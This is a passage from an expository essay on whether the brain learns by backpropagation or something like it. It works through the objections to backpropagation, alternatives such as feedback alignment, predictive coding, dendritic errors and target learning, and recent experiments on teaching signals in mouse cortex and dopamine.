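A shared dopamine error may be enough for one layer of synapses, but in a deeper network each neuron needs an error of its own. Backpropagation calculates these errors with one equation, which it applies layer by layer from the output backwards:

δₗ = (Wₗ₊₁ᵀ δₗ₊₁) ⊙ f′(zₗ)

Here δₗ is a list of errors, one for each neuron in layer l, whereas earlier δ stood for the single TD error. A positive error means the neuron should have been more active. Wₗ₊₁ contains the weights from layer l to the next layer, and the T means backpropagation uses them in reverse, from the receiving neuron to the sending one. The total input to each neuron is zₗ, and f′(zₗ) is how steeply its output rises with that input. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying neuron by neuron.

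Suppose a neuron connects to two output neurons with weights of 2 and −1, and their errors are 0.5 and 0.2. The neuron's own error is the weighted sum of these errors, 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.2 = 0.8, multiplied by the slope of its activation function. Each synapse onto the neuron changes in proportion to the neuron's error times the activity of the cell sending the input.

### Objections to each part of the equation

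Francis Crick thought it very unlikely that brains use backpropagation. In *The recent excitement about neural networks* (1989), he objected that the method seemed to require information to travel rapidly backwards along axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's output. Neuroscientists have since objected to almost every part of the backpropagation equation.

The reversed weights, Wₗ₊₁ᵀ, cause the **weight transport problem**. Synapses transmit in one direction, so errors would have to return through other synapses whose strengths matched those of the forward synapses and kept matching as both changed. *Theories of Error Back-Propagation in the Brain* (Whittington and Bogacz, 2019) reports that cortical neurons are connected in both directions more often than chance would predict, but not always. The signs of the weights are also a problem, because gradient descent can turn a positive weight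 into a negative one, but a biological synapse can't switch from exciting a cell to inhibiting it.

The errors in the next layer, δₗ₊₁, can be positive or negative, but a neuron's firing rate can't go below zero. A neuron could represent a negative error by firing less than usual, though many cortical neurons fire so rarely that their rates can't fall much. It is also unclear where the brain would keep these errors. In an ordinary artificial network, a separate program calculates them, and the units only compute in the forward direction.

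The slope f′(zₗ) is a problem because a neuron either spikes or doesn't. A tiny increase in input usually changes nothing and occasionally adds a whole spike, so the slope is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the threshold. This is probably the least serious objection, since engineers have trained spiking networks by replacing the jump with a smooth curve.

Backpropagation also keeps errors separate from the network's activity. It finishes the forward pass before sending errors backwards, and the errors don't change any unit's activity. But feedback in the cortex arrives while cells are still responding to sensory input, and it changes how they fire.

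Finally, the slope and the activity of the sending cell must both come from the moment when the network made its prediction. This matters most for learning over time. Engineers normally train networks on sequences with **backpropagation through time**, which stores the activity of every unit at every step and then works backwards from the end. For a ten-second spoken sentence, at one step per millisecond, it stores 10,000 values per unit, and no one has found a similar recording in the brain.

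Early theories avoided most of these difficulties by sending every neuron the same global error. Whittington and Bogacz report that such networks learn slowly and get worse as they grow. More recent proposals try to give each neuron its own error, or an approximation of it.

### Random feedback weights

The simplest answer to the weight transport problem is to stop requiring the weights to match. In **feedback alignment**, errors return through fixed random weights B, which replace Wₗ₊₁ᵀ in the equation. Timothy Lillicrap and others introduced the method in *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning* (2016).

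A network with two weights in a row shows how this can work. The input is 1, the first weight is 0, the second weight is −0.5, the correct output is 2, and the learning rate is 0.25. The output starts at 0, so the error is 2. Backpropagation would multiply this error by the second weight, −0.5, and so lower the first weight. Feedback alignment instead multiplies the error by a random feedback weight, here 1, and raises the first weight by 0.25 × 2 × 1 = 0.5. Both methods change the second weight by 0.25 times the error times the activity of the middle neuron.

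| Updates so far | First weight | Second weight | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| 2 | 1.06 | −0.22 | −0.23 |
| 3 | 1.62 | 0.37 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 1.97 | 0.94 | 1.85 |
| 5 | 2.01 | 1.01 | 2.03 |

The first update makes the output worse because the feedback has the wrong sign, but it also makes the middle neuron active. Since this neuron is active and the output is too low, the learning rule increases the second weight until it becomes positive. This forward weight now has the same sign as the feedback weight, and the error falls quickly.

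In a larger network, the feedback doesn't have to be right for every neuron. *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning* gives the condition that eᵀWBe must be positive on average, where e is the list of output errors, W holds the forward weights and B holds the feedback weights. For a single output and two neurons with forward weights of 2 and −1 and feedback weights of 1 and 0.5, WB is 2 × 1 + (−1) × 0.5 = 1.5, so the condition is met. The second neuron's feedback has the wrong sign, but the two feedback signals together still improve the output. Their combined direction is about 53 degrees away from the one backpropagation would give.

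*Deep Learning With Asymmetric Connections and Hebbian Updates* (2019) reports that feedback alignment works well in shallow networks but gets worse as layers are added, although rescaling each layer's outputs helps with some designs. *Meta-learning biologically plausible plasticity rules with random feedback pathways* (2023) addresses this weakness by using an automated search to find better rules for updating synapses. Feedback alignment also doesn't answer the other objections, since something still has to carry signed errors backwards without disturbing the forward activity.

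The feedback weights could also learn, as John Kolen and Jordan Pollack proposed in 1994. If a forward synapse and its feedback partner always change by the same amount, and both also lose 1 percent of their strength at each step, any initial difference between them shrinks by 1 percent per step. After 500 steps, less than 1 percent of it is left. Their method removes the need to copy weights, but two separate synapses must receive the same pair of signals at the same time.

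### Errors as changes in activity

Lillicrap, Santoro and colleagues argue in *Backpropagation and the brain* (2020) that feedback could change the activity of neurons, and that synapses could learn from the difference between activity with and without feedback. A brain may therefore not need separate signals for errors.

Suppose an output neuron predicts 0.4, the correct value turns out to be 1, and the activity of the sending cell is 0.5. Before scaling by the learning rate, the gradient rule strengthens the synapse by (1 − 0.4) × 0.5 = 0.3. The synapse can make the same change in two stages. During the prediction, it weakens by 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. When the outcome arrives and the neuron's activity rises to 1, it strengthens by 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, for a net change of 0.3. In earlier layers, the outcome spreads back through feedback connections and shifts each neuron's activity up or down by an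 amount that approximates that neuron's error.

Encoding errors as changes in activity allows for negative errors, because the difference between two positive firing rates can be negative. Feedback also no longer has to leave ordinary activity undisturbed, since its effect on that activity is the error. However, the connections in the two directions still need to match at least roughly for these changes to resemble the errors in the equation. The synapses also need a signal that distinguishes the prediction stage from the outcome stage, because they must weaken in one and strengthen in the other. Whittington and Bogacz describe a version in which synapses respond continuously to how fast the receiving neuron's activity is changing. It needs only one learning rule, but something still has to switch learning off when no correct answer is available.

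O'Reilly (2026) gives the most detailed version in *This is how the Neocortex Learns*, arguing that the cortex learns by predicting what it will sense next, so the correct answer always arrives a moment later. In his theory, the same cells represent first the prediction and then the outcome. These cells are in the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that exchanges signals with the cortex. Many weak connections from higher cortical areas produce the prediction, then a few very strong connections from lower areas fire in a burst and impose the outcome. The cycle takes about 200 milliseconds, and the thalamus sends both states back to the cortex.

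O'Reilly also suggests how a synapse could measure the change, which is to subtract a slow running average of activity from a fast one. If activity jumps from 0.4 to 1, the fast average might reach 0.9 when the slow one has reached only 0.6, so the difference is positive. If activity is steady, the two averages are equal and the synapse stays the same. He proposes that two competing enzymes play these roles, with a faster one (CaMKII) strengthening the synapse and a slower one (DAPK1) weakening it. An experiment on pairs of neurons in brain tissue produced the pattern of changes he expected, but it didn't measure whether the enzymes have the speeds his theory needs.

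He claims that no other theory explains cortical learning at every level, from the mathematics to the chemistry. He argues in part that a theory must approximate backpropagation, because no other algorithm has trained comparably powerful networks. This assumes that evolution also produced the method that works best on engineers' computers, and much of the dispute is about whether it did.

### Errors in separate cells

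**Predictive coding** uses separate neurons to represent errors. Each "value" neuron has a partner that calculates the difference between its value and the value predicted by the previous layer. When only an input is present, the values adjust until all the errors are zero, and the network gives the same output as an ordinary network. When the correct output is also present, the values in between adjust to a balance between fitting the input and fitting the output, and some errors remain.

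A network with an input of 1, a first weight of 1 and a second weight of 2 predicts an output of 2. If the correct output is 4 and the output is held at that value, the middle value settles at 1.8. The middle error is then 1.8 − 1 = 0.8, and the output error is 4 − 2 × 1.8 = 0.4. The middle error is twice the output error, as the backward equation requires when the second weight is 2. Backpropagation would give a middle error of 4 and an output error of 2. The errors here are smaller because the middle value has already moved from 1 to 1.8, which brings the prediction closer to 4.

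The weight changes in predictive coding approximate the gradient. Predictive coding changes the two weights in the ratio 0.8 to 0.72, and backpropagation changes them in the ratio 4 to 2, so the two directions are about 15 degrees apart. They become closer when the correct output differs only slightly from the predicted one.

Predictive coding needs no signal to switch between predicting and learning, because the synapses don't change when the errors are zero. But each error neuron must connect to one particular value neuron, and Whittington and Bogacz know of no evidence for such precise pairing in the cortex. Signals also take longer because they pass through an error neuron between layers, so a prediction in a ten-layer network crosses 19 synapses instead of 9. The standard version uses matching weights in both directions, and error neurons still have to represent negative numbers. O'Reilly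 adds that cortical cells and layers are so densely interconnected that separate channels for errors and values would be hard to maintain.

### Errors in dendrites

A single neuron might hold a value and an error in different parts of the cell. The main excitatory cells of the cortex, called pyramidal cells, have two sets of **dendrites**, the branches that receive signals. Signals from the senses arrive mainly at the basal dendrites, near the cell body, and feedback from other areas arrives mainly at the apical dendrites, farther away (Hu, Glatz and Palmer, 2026, *Local processors*). Strong input to the apical dendrites can set off a long electrical event that makes the cell fire a burst of spikes and can also change its synapses.

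Galloni, Peddada and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular and subcellular specialization enables biology-constrained deep learning*, built an artificial network with this arrangement. It learns in several steps:

1. The network responds to an image, and feedback from each layer excites the apical dendrites in the layer below.
2. Inhibitory cells learn to cancel this feedback. If the feedback is 3 and the inhibition is also 3, the apical dendrite is at 0 and the synapses don't change.
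3. A teaching signal pushes the output neurons towards the correct answer. The feedback to a cell in the layer below might rise to 3.4.
4. The inhibition hasn't predicted the change, so 0.4 is left over in the apical dendrite. This is the cell's error.
5. The error changes the synapses onto the cell and also makes the cell slightly more active, which passes a teaching signal to the next layer down.

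An error can be negative when inhibition is stronger than feedback, and it stays mostly separate from the ordinary sensory response. Galloni and colleagues also prevented synapses from switching between excitation and inhibition. They began with feedback weights that matched the forward weights, but report that the method still works when the two start out different and learn separately.

The network depends heavily on its inhibitory cells. When the researchers fixed the synapses onto those cells at random strengths, the feedback didn't cancel properly, the weight changes pointed far from the gradient, and the network classified images poorly. An earlier dendritic model had a similar weakness. According to Whittington and Bogacz, its inhibitory cells ideally had to be trained before the rest of the network, and they relied on one-to-one connections.

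Galloni and colleagues also tested a network with no feedback between layers. The lower layers used a **Hebbian** rule, which strengthens a synapse when the cells on both sides are active together. Their neurons became selective for particular images, but many came to prefer something like the average picture of a digit, and the network again classified poorly. Local rules can find patterns in the input, but without feedback from higher layers they cannot favour the patterns useful for the task.

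### Targets instead of errors

In target learning, feedback gives each neuron a target level of activity, and the synapses change until the forward connections produce that activity without the feedback. In the classic version, a second pathway learns to run the network in reverse by estimating which activity in one layer would have produced a given output in the next. Feeding the correct answer into this reverse pathway gives every neuron its target.

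Targets are ordinary levels of activity, so they don't require negative firing rates, and the reverse pathway doesn't need to match the forward weights. But the reverse pathway has to learn an inverse of the forward computation, and that inverse may not exist. Thousands of very different photographs should all produce the answer "dog", so that answer alone can't determine what the activity in earlier layers should have been.

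Target learning can also differ from the gradient. Suppose one neuron drives output A with a weight of 2, another drives output B with a weight of 0.5, and both outputs are too low by 1. Backpropagation gives the neurons errors of 2 and 0.5, because the first has more influence on its output. Target learning inverts the weights to find how far each neuron must move to correct its output, which is 0.5 for the first and 2 for the second. Both methods raise both neurons and reduce the error, but their directions are about 62 degrees apart. Dendritic target propagation, the method of Galloni and colleagues, doesn't calculate this inverse. Its dendritic errors are weighted sums of the pushes in the layer above, and can approach the gradient.

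### Learning over time

All of these methods still need to store past activity when a result comes late. In **eligibility propagation**, or e-prop, each synapse stores it as a fading trace of recent activity in the two cells it connects. When an error signal arrives, the synapse changes by the signal times the trace. E-prop thus extends the traces required by a dopamine rule to networks whose neurons also send signals to one another.

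The network never has to run backwards or keep a full recording of its activity. The method loses some accuracy because each synapse's trace records how the synapse affected its own cell, but not the effects that passed through other cells and came back later. The usual version also needs a separate error signal for each neuron.

Barretto-Bittar, Levina and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion of Neuromodulators for Temporal Credit Assignment*, relaxed this last requirement. Their spiking networks had only 10 percent of the possible feedback connections, so most neurons received no direct error signal. Instead, the signals spread to neighbouring cells, as some chemicals do in the brain. In one task, the network received seven cues from the left or the right and, after a delay, had to report which side had produced more. Spreading the signals improved learning in this task and two others, and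 brought e-prop closer to backpropagation through time. This suggests that an imprecise chemical signal can help with credit assignment, at least in small networks.

### How well the methods scale

For years, researchers tested such methods mainly on pictures of handwritten digits. Whittington and Bogacz list error rates of about 2 to 3 percent for a method based on two phases of activity, 1.7 percent for predictive coding and 1.96 percent for the earlier dendritic model. Ordinary networks have similar error rates, but the task is so easy that mediocre methods do almost as well as good ones.

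In 2018, Sergey Bartunov and colleagues tested feedback alignment and several kinds of target learning on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories. They used networks that didn't share weights between different parts of an image, since brains have no obvious way to do so. Backpropagation misclassified about 71 percent of the test images, feedback alignment about 93 percent, and target learning more than 98 percent, compared with 99.9 percent for random guessing.

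Better feedback weights closed most of the gap. Also in 2018, Will Xiao and colleagues got much better results on ImageNet with feedback weights that had the same signs as the forward weights but not the same sizes. The next year, Mohamed Akrout and colleagues almost matched backpropagation by letting the feedback weights learn, in one case with Kolen and Pollack's rule. Both groups used convolutional networks, which do share weights, and left the other objections unanswered. Their results therefore show that weight transport is not a serious obstacle by itself, but they don't show that a complete biological method can learn ImageNet.

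In 2025, Francesco Innocenti and colleagues trained predictive coding networks with up to 128 layers on simple image classification tasks. Earlier predictive coding networks had been hard to train with far fewer layers. Galloni and colleagues tested their network, which satisfies many more biological constraints, on handwritten digits. Realism still trades off against scale, and the largest networks still depend on backpropagation and its close relatives.

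This is weaker evidence against the brain using such methods than it may appear. Al Mubasher and Awad point out that AI chips are built for large batches of identical calculations, so they run backpropagation well and local, irregular updates inefficiently. Predictive coding, for instance, needs many steps of simulated settling for each example, but physical neurons would all settle at once. Hu and colleagues describe how backpropagation becomes inefficient on hardware whose parts are spread out and share little memory, as in a brain, because it has to store activity and coordinate the forward and backward passes. Still, until somebody trains a highly capable network with one of these methods, there is no proof that any of them is powerful enough to explain human learning.

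### Why successful learning must follow the gradient

In 2023, the neuroscientists Blake Richards and Konrad Kording argued that the study of synaptic change has always been about gradients, even when researchers didn't use the word. Their argument applies whatever mechanism the brain turns out to have. If a small change Δw in the synapses alters the loss L, then

change in L ≈ ∇L · Δw

The right-hand side is the sum, over all synapses, of each synapse's slope times its change. The loss falls only if this sum is negative, so the change must point less than 90 degrees away from the direction of steepest descent. A rule that reliably improves performance through small changes must therefore move the synapses at least partly down the gradient on average.

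The toy network near the start of this discussion had a gradient of (−32, −24). Suppose a rule correctly raises the second weight by 0.01 but wrongly lowers the first by 0.005. The loss changes by about 32 × 0.005 − 24 × 0.01 = −0.08, so performance improves even though the combined change was about 80 degrees from the best direction.

The argument is sound, but it requires very little. *Frozen algorithms* (2021) separates any synaptic change into a good part, which lies along the gradient, and a bad part, which doesn't. How fast an animal can learn depends on their proportions and on how much harm the bad part does. The bad part matters because the approximation above holds only for small steps. In a curved landscape, a step that starts downhill can end higher than it began.

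*Optimal plasticity for memory maintenance during ongoing synaptic change* (2021) derives the best step size, which is the steepness of the slope times the cosine of the angle between the step and the steepest downhill direction, divided by the curvature along the step. If the steepness is 2 and the curvature is 1, the best length for a perfectly aligned step is 2, which lowers the loss by 2. For a step with a cosine of 0.1, the best length is only 0.2, which lowers the loss by 0.02. A step of 0.4 in the same direction leaves the loss unchanged. With equal curvature, a learning rule whose steps have a tenth of the cosine makes a hundredth of the progress per step, even if it always uses the best step size.

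The mechanisms discussed above could matter most for how closely a brain's learning rule agrees with the gradient. Because a brain has so many synapses to change, its rule could agree only faintly with the gradient and still meet Richards and Kording's condition. But learning might then be far too slow for a child to learn to speak. People learn quickly, which suggests that brains follow the gradient more closely than this, although inherited structure could also make the learning problem easier.

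The argument also does not cover every kind of improvement. A single frightening event that someone remembers for years may have caused large synaptic changes all at once, and the small-step approximation may not hold for changes that large. When someone performs better after reading the instructions, the improvement may come mainly from changes in neural activity, at least at first, rather than from changes in synapses.

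### What it means to use gradients

People who say that the brain uses gradients may be making any of three claims. The strongest is that the brain computes them, meaning that some physical quantity in or near each neuron equals that neuron's error in the backward equation. Predictive coding comes close to this when the predicted output differs only slightly from the correct one. For the claim to be true, there would have to be an answer to every objection raised from Crick onward, including the objection that feedback weights must match forward weights.

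A more moderate claim is that the brain approximates gradients. Each neuron would get its own teaching signal, which would depend on how the neuron affects the outcome but could be noisy, have the wrong size or sometimes even have the wrong sign. Feedback alignment, differences in activity, dendritic errors and some kinds of target learning would all count as approximations, though there is no agreed limit on how large the angle between an approximation and the true gradient can be.

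The least demanding claim about gradients in the brain is that synaptic changes point the same way as the gradient on average. Richards and Kording's argument implies that this is almost certainly true wherever an animal gradually improves through small synaptic changes. A global reward signal combined with random variation in activity could produce such changes without any neuron-specific teaching signal.

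Anyone making either of the two stronger claims also needs to specify the objective whose gradient they mean. *Desiderata for normative models of synaptic plasticity* (2023) shows that infinitely many objectives can share the same best setting of the synapses, so researchers can't identify the brain's objective just by finding one that its synapses minimize. An animal might appear to be reducing its errors in a task when its cortex is learning to predict what it will see.

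*Natural-gradient learning for spiking neurons* (2022) explains that, even with a known objective, the steepest direction depends on how one measures a synapse's strength. Suppose a signal from a distant dendrite shrinks to a tenth of its size on the way to the cell body. A change in strength measured at the dendrite then affects the loss a tenth as much as the same change measured at the cell body. Gradient descent therefore makes the change at the dendrite a tenth as large, and that change also shrinks to a tenth on the way to the cell body. Gradient descent on strength measured at the cell body would have a hundred times the effect. The weakest claim avoids this problem, because a change that lowers the loss does so however one measures strength.

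A model can also use gradient descent to predict how a brain will change even if the brain itself doesn't use gradient descent. *Hierarchical optimization predicts plasticity in the macaque inferior temporal cortex* (2026) reports some success predicting changes in monkeys' brains after training, but notes that gradient descent may only show what an efficient change would look like.

Sourbut's suggestion that brains might not use gradients at all is therefore reasonable for the first two claims but very hard to defend for the third. The third claim does little to help choose between brains and evolution as guides to AI, though, because natural selection also moves a population toward higher fitness on average. If brains learn more like trained networks than evolution does, the most likely reason is that neurons receive individual teaching signals.

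## Experiments on teaching signals and learning rules in the brain

Testing whether neurons receive individual teaching signals is difficult because the right signal for a neuron depends on how the neuron affects behaviour, and nobody knows this for the neurons involved in ordinary skills. Valerio Francioni, who studied the question at MIT, gave MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences the example of someone learning the piano. Recordings might show brain changes that accompany the person's progress, but he wouldn't know which neurons to make more active to improve the person's playing. Without knowing that, he also couldn't recognize a correct teaching signal if he recorded one.

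### Neurons with known effects

In *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by using a task in which they decided how each neuron affected success. *Nature* published the study in February 2026, but the figures below come from the January 2025 preprint.

The researchers chose eight or ten pyramidal cells in the retrosplenial cortex of each of six mice and randomly divided each mouse's cells into two equal groups, called plus cells and minus cells. Each mouse watched a striped patch on a screen. The patch turned closer to horizontal the more active the plus cells were compared with the minus cells, and the mouse received sugar water if the patch reached horizontal within 28 seconds. The researchers set the difficulty so that the cells' ordinary activity would succeed about half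 the time.

The mice succeeded on 63 percent of trials in the first eight days and 80 percent in the next six. Their minus cells became much quieter, while their plus cells stayed about as active as before.

Feedback from other areas arrives mainly at a pyramidal cell's apical dendrites, so Francioni and colleagues looked for teaching signals there. They used a protein that glows when a cell is active, and measured the glow under a microscope near the cell body and farther out along the apical dendrite. The two places nearly always lit up together, but the relative sizes of their flashes varied. If a certain flash at the cell body usually comes with a dendritic flash of size 10, but this time the dendritic flash is 13, the extra 3 suggests that the dendrite received some excitation of its own. Anaesthesia, which reduces feedback to the cortex, made the dendritic flashes smaller than expected,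 which supports this interpretation.

The table gives the average difference from the expected dendritic flash, in standard deviations.

| | Plus cells | Minus cells |
|---|---|---|
| Patch turning towards the target | 0.005 | −0.14 |
| Patch turning away from the target | −0.10 | 0.05 |

The dendrites of the two groups changed in opposite directions, in line with each group's effect on the patch. If all the cells had received one shared signal, both groups' dendrites would have changed in the same direction. The sign of the dendritic signals also predicted how the cells' overall activity changed during training.

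The differences between the groups are small, about 0.15 standard deviations. The preprint reports p-values below one in a million, but its test includes 292 "plus" cells when six mice can have at most 30, so it must treat the same cell on different days as separate evidence. I find it more convincing that all six mice showed the pattern.

In a second set of mice, the researchers used light to activate cells in the outermost layer of the cortex that inhibit apical dendrites. The opposite signals disappeared and the mice failed to learn. They succeeded on 51 percent of trials early in training and 56 percent later, neither reliably better than chance. The light also reduced the number of flashes at the cell bodies by about four fifths. The researchers recalibrated the task with the light on so that these mice didn't start at a disadvantage, but cells that are nearly silent may learn little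 whatever signals reach their dendrites.

### Which learning rules fit the signals

Francioni and colleagues acknowledge that the dendritic signals might help the cells do the task at each moment rather than change synapses. The patch turns towards the target because the plus cells become more active relative to the minus cells, so extra input to the plus cells' dendrites could be causing the improvement rather than responding to it. The opposite pattern remained among cells whose bodies were equally active whether the error was rising or falling, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't exclude it.

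Dendrites elsewhere in the cortex seem to carry less specific signals. In *Unsigned temporal difference errors in cortical L5 dendrites during learning*, Schoenfeld, Kollmorgen and colleagues recorded from a region that processes touch from the whiskers. Eight mice learned to lick for water after touching one grade of sandpaper but not another. Some dendritic branches responded to the water at first, but responded less as the mice improved. Others came to respond to the events that predicted water, especially the touch of the sandpaper.

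This signal resembles a TD error that moves from the reward to its cue, but it has no sign. If a mouse expects a reward of 0.5, the unsigned error is 0.5 whether it gets 1 or 0. Such a signal could mark a moment as important, but it couldn't determine whether a cell should become more or less active. Yet when Schoenfeld and colleagues inhibited the apical dendrites around the time of the outcome, untrained mice failed to learn. So the similar failure in Francioni's mice isn't enough to show that learning requires opposite signals for different cells.

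Even if the opposite signals are teaching signals, they don't show whether the brain uses backpropagation or target learning, because both would produce them. Suppose a mouse has four plus cells and four minus cells, and the gap between their average activities has to grow by 0.4. Backpropagation multiplies 0.4 by each cell's effect on the gap, which gives an error of 0.1 for each plus cell and −0.1 for each minus cell. Target learning could raise every plus cell by 0.2 and lower every minus cell by 0.2. These changes are twice as large as the errors, but their signs and proportions are the same. The two methods gave different directions in an earlier example because it had two outputs and its neurons affected them unequally. A brain-computer task with those features might distinguish the two methods.

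One of Francioni's results counts against textbook backpropagation, in which the error depends on the distance from the target. Under that rule, a plus cell should receive a positive error while the patch is far from horizontal, whether the patch is turning toward the target or away from it. The dendritic signals instead depended on whether the distance was shrinking or growing. Francioni and colleagues suggest that a kind of target learning called difference target propagation might also explain their data. They don't know whether the signals come from higher cortical areas, from chemicals such as dopamine or from local circuits. They also don't know whether errors pass from layer to layer, as backpropagation requires.

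Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2023) claimed in the abstract of their first preprint version to have found the first biological evidence of "a backpropagation-like solution" to credit assignment. In the 2025 abstract, they instead claim the first evidence of "a vectorized instructive signal", meaning one that differs between neurons. They name target propagation and reinforcement learning alongside backpropagation as methods that use such signals. The newer wording describes the finding better.

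### Tests of target learning

Another way to distinguish the rules is to test whether feedback changes a cell's firing, which it should in target learning but not in textbook backpropagation.

de Haan (2024), in *Biological evidence that the cortex does not implement backpropagation*, a conference abstract with three co-authors, describes a detailed model of a pyramidal cell. In the model, input to the apical dendrites makes the cell fire faster and also guides changes in the synapses on its basal dendrites. The group reports that experiments on slices of mouse prefrontal cortex confirmed these predictions.

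The group then built networks from the model cells and compared them with recordings of **reactivations**, in which cells that responded to an earlier stimulus spontaneously become active together again. Target learning, but not backpropagation, produced activity like that in the cortex before and during reactivations. *Target learning rather than backpropagation explains learning in the mammalian neocortex* (2025), a later abstract from the group, reaches the same conclusion using recordings that Nguyen and colleagues published in 2024. In those recordings, early reactivations differed from the mouse's latest response to an image and looked more like its future responses, as one would expect if reactivations served as targets.

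The evidence is weaker than the titles suggest. Neither abstract reports how much better target learning fits the recordings, and the comparison depends on the group's assumptions about how each rule would appear in a living cortex. Some approximations to backpropagation encode errors as changes in activity, so they also allow feedback to alter a cell's firing. *Hierarchical Target Learning in the Mammalian Neocortex*, the group's preprint about the cell model, concludes more cautiously that the group's version of target learning "cannot be easily cast into" backpropagation.

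The two rules may also be ends of a range. *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits*, a modelling paper from April 2026, describes a circuit with an adjustable setting for how strongly errors push the cells' activity. The circuit learns much as backpropagation does when the push is weak, and learns from targets when it is strong.

### A synapse that responds to change

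O'Reilly, who believes that the cortex approximates backpropagation, has also tested his theory in an experiment. Jang, Flores and colleagues (2026), in *Synaptic Plasticity as a Function of the Temporal Derivative*, a preprint he co-wrote, examined whether a synapse responds to the change in activity between a prediction and its outcome. The proposed rule is

Δw = x⁺y⁺ − x⁻y⁻

Here x is the activity of the sending cell and y that of the receiving cell. The minus signs mark the first 100 milliseconds of a cycle, which represent the prediction, and the plus signs mark the next 100, which represent the outcome. If low activity counts as 1 and high activity as 2, a rise from low to high in both cells gives 2 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 3, a fall gives −3, and steady activity gives 0. Under a standard Hebbian rule, the connection would instead strengthen most when both cells are highly active throughout.

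The researchers stimulated cells in slices of mouse hippocampus and compared the strength of the synapses about half an hour later with their strength beforehand.

| Activity in the two halves of the cycle | Prediction of the rule | Relative strength afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Low, then high | Stronger | 1.42 |
| High, then low | Weaker | 0.73 |
| Low throughout | No change | 1.12 |
| High throughout | No change | 1.09 |

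Neither kind of steady activity produced a significant change. Jang and colleagues consider the results critical support for the idea that the neocortex, which makes up most of the human cortex, learns by backpropagation. But the hippocampus isn't part of the neocortex, and the researchers imposed the changes in activity themselves. In a living brain, feedback would have to move each cell's activity in the right direction, and this experiment didn't test whether it does. A synapse that strengthens when activity rises would work just as well for target learning.

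The rule also differs from TD learning, although both rely on differences over time. Jang and colleagues explain that dopamine cells represent a temporal difference directly in their firing rate, whereas in this rule the difference is only a change in a cell's ordinary activity.

### Settling activity before changing synapses

*Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation* (Song, Millidge and colleagues, 2024) argues that brains learn better than they could with backpropagation because neurons settle into the activity they should have had before synapses change. The paper calls this **prospective configuration** and shows it is closely related to target learning.

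Their example is a bear that sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day it smells the salmon but hears nothing, perhaps because of an ear injury. The bear needs to lower its expectation of the sound without losing its expectation of the smell.

Suppose the sight of the river activates one middle neuron, which predicts both the sound and the smell, and all activities and weights start at 1. The error is −1 for the sound and 0 for the smell. Backpropagation lowers the weight from the middle neuron to the sound. It also lowers the weight from the sight to the middle neuron, which weakens the prediction of the smell even though that prediction was correct.

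Song and colleagues use predictive coding networks, which let the middle neuron settle before any weight changes. The sight of the river pulls it towards 1, the silence towards 0 and the smell towards 1, so it settles at 2/3. At that level it would predict a smell of only 2/3, which reveals an error of 1/3. The network therefore strengthens the weight to the smell, partly making up for the weaker middle neuron. With learning rates of 0.2 for backpropagation and 0.5 for predictive coding, one update lowers the expected sound by about the same amount:

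| Expectation | Before | After backpropagation | After prospective configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 1 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Smell | 1 | 0.80 | 0.93 |

Song and colleagues found less interference in larger simulated networks too, and a 15-layer network learned image classification faster with prospective configuration. They report further advantages when a network has few examples or has to learn after every experience, as animals do. Engineers usually average over many examples before each update, so they didn't design their methods for the conditions these tests favour.

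Simulations of prospective configuration also reproduce results that backpropagation doesn't explain naturally, from experiments on movement, fear and reward learning in people and animals. Outcomes plausibly change cortical activity before synapses change. For instance, when animals predict juice, the juice quickly changes activity in several cortical areas. But any method that encodes errors as changes in activity also predicts this, so this evidence doesn't favor prospective configuration over those methods.

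Brains that learn by prospective configuration could still be using gradients. In a predictive coding network, activity settles to reduce a sum of squared errors, and each weight then changes in proportion to the slope of that sum. The network follows a gradient, though not exactly the gradient of the output error that backpropagation computes. Evidence against backpropagation in the cortex therefore doesn't necessarily support Sourbut's suggestion that brains might not use gradients at all.

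### Dopamine errors in a deep network

Researchers who run experiments on dopamine usually study what error the cells signal, while theorists of the cortex study how an error could train several layers. In *Dopamine encodes deep network teaching signals for individual learning trajectories*, Liebana, Laffere and colleagues (2025) studied both questions together. They trained 40 mice to turn a wheel left or right according to which side of a screen showed a striped pattern, and rewarded each correct choice with a drop of water. Thirty mice reached at least 70 percent accuracy, after a median of 19 days and 3,376 trials.

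Some mice learned to respond to the pattern on either side. Others learned the rule for only one side. For example, some turned right when they saw a pattern on the right and turned left otherwise. This worked equally well because every ordinary trial had a pattern on one side or the other. A mouse's early preference for one side predicted weeks in advance which of these solutions it would use.

Liebana and colleagues found that dopamine release in the dorsolateral striatum reflected these solutions. Dopamine responded weakly to rewards after the pattern a mouse used and strongly to rewards after the one it ignored. They interpret the signal as a partial prediction error, which compares the reward with what the visible patterns alone predict and leaves out anything the mouse inferred from a pattern's absence. If the prediction instead took account of everything the mouse had learned, a mouse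 that used only the right-hand pattern but chose correctly 80 percent of the time on both sides would have the same error on either side, 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 for a reward worth 1.

The researchers tested this by changing dopamine release. When they suppressed it at random times throughout training, five mice stayed at around 50 percent accuracy, although the mice still developed side preferences and became faster. In trained mice with one-sided solutions, stimulating dopamine release after wrong choices reduced accuracy only on trials with the pattern the mice used. Giving water after wrong choices affected all kinds of trial, especially those with the pattern the mice ignored. Dopamine in this part of the striatum thus seems to account for only some of what a mouse learns from a reward.

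The researchers explained these results with a network that estimates the values of turning left and turning right. Its first layer of weights represents the cortex, and its second represents the cortex's connections to the striatum. The first layer learns from an error based on all the inputs. In the second layer, connections that carry visual information learn from an error based on that information alone. This error corresponds to the measured dopamine. Connections that carry information common to every trial have their own error. The network learns by gradient descent on the squares of these errors.

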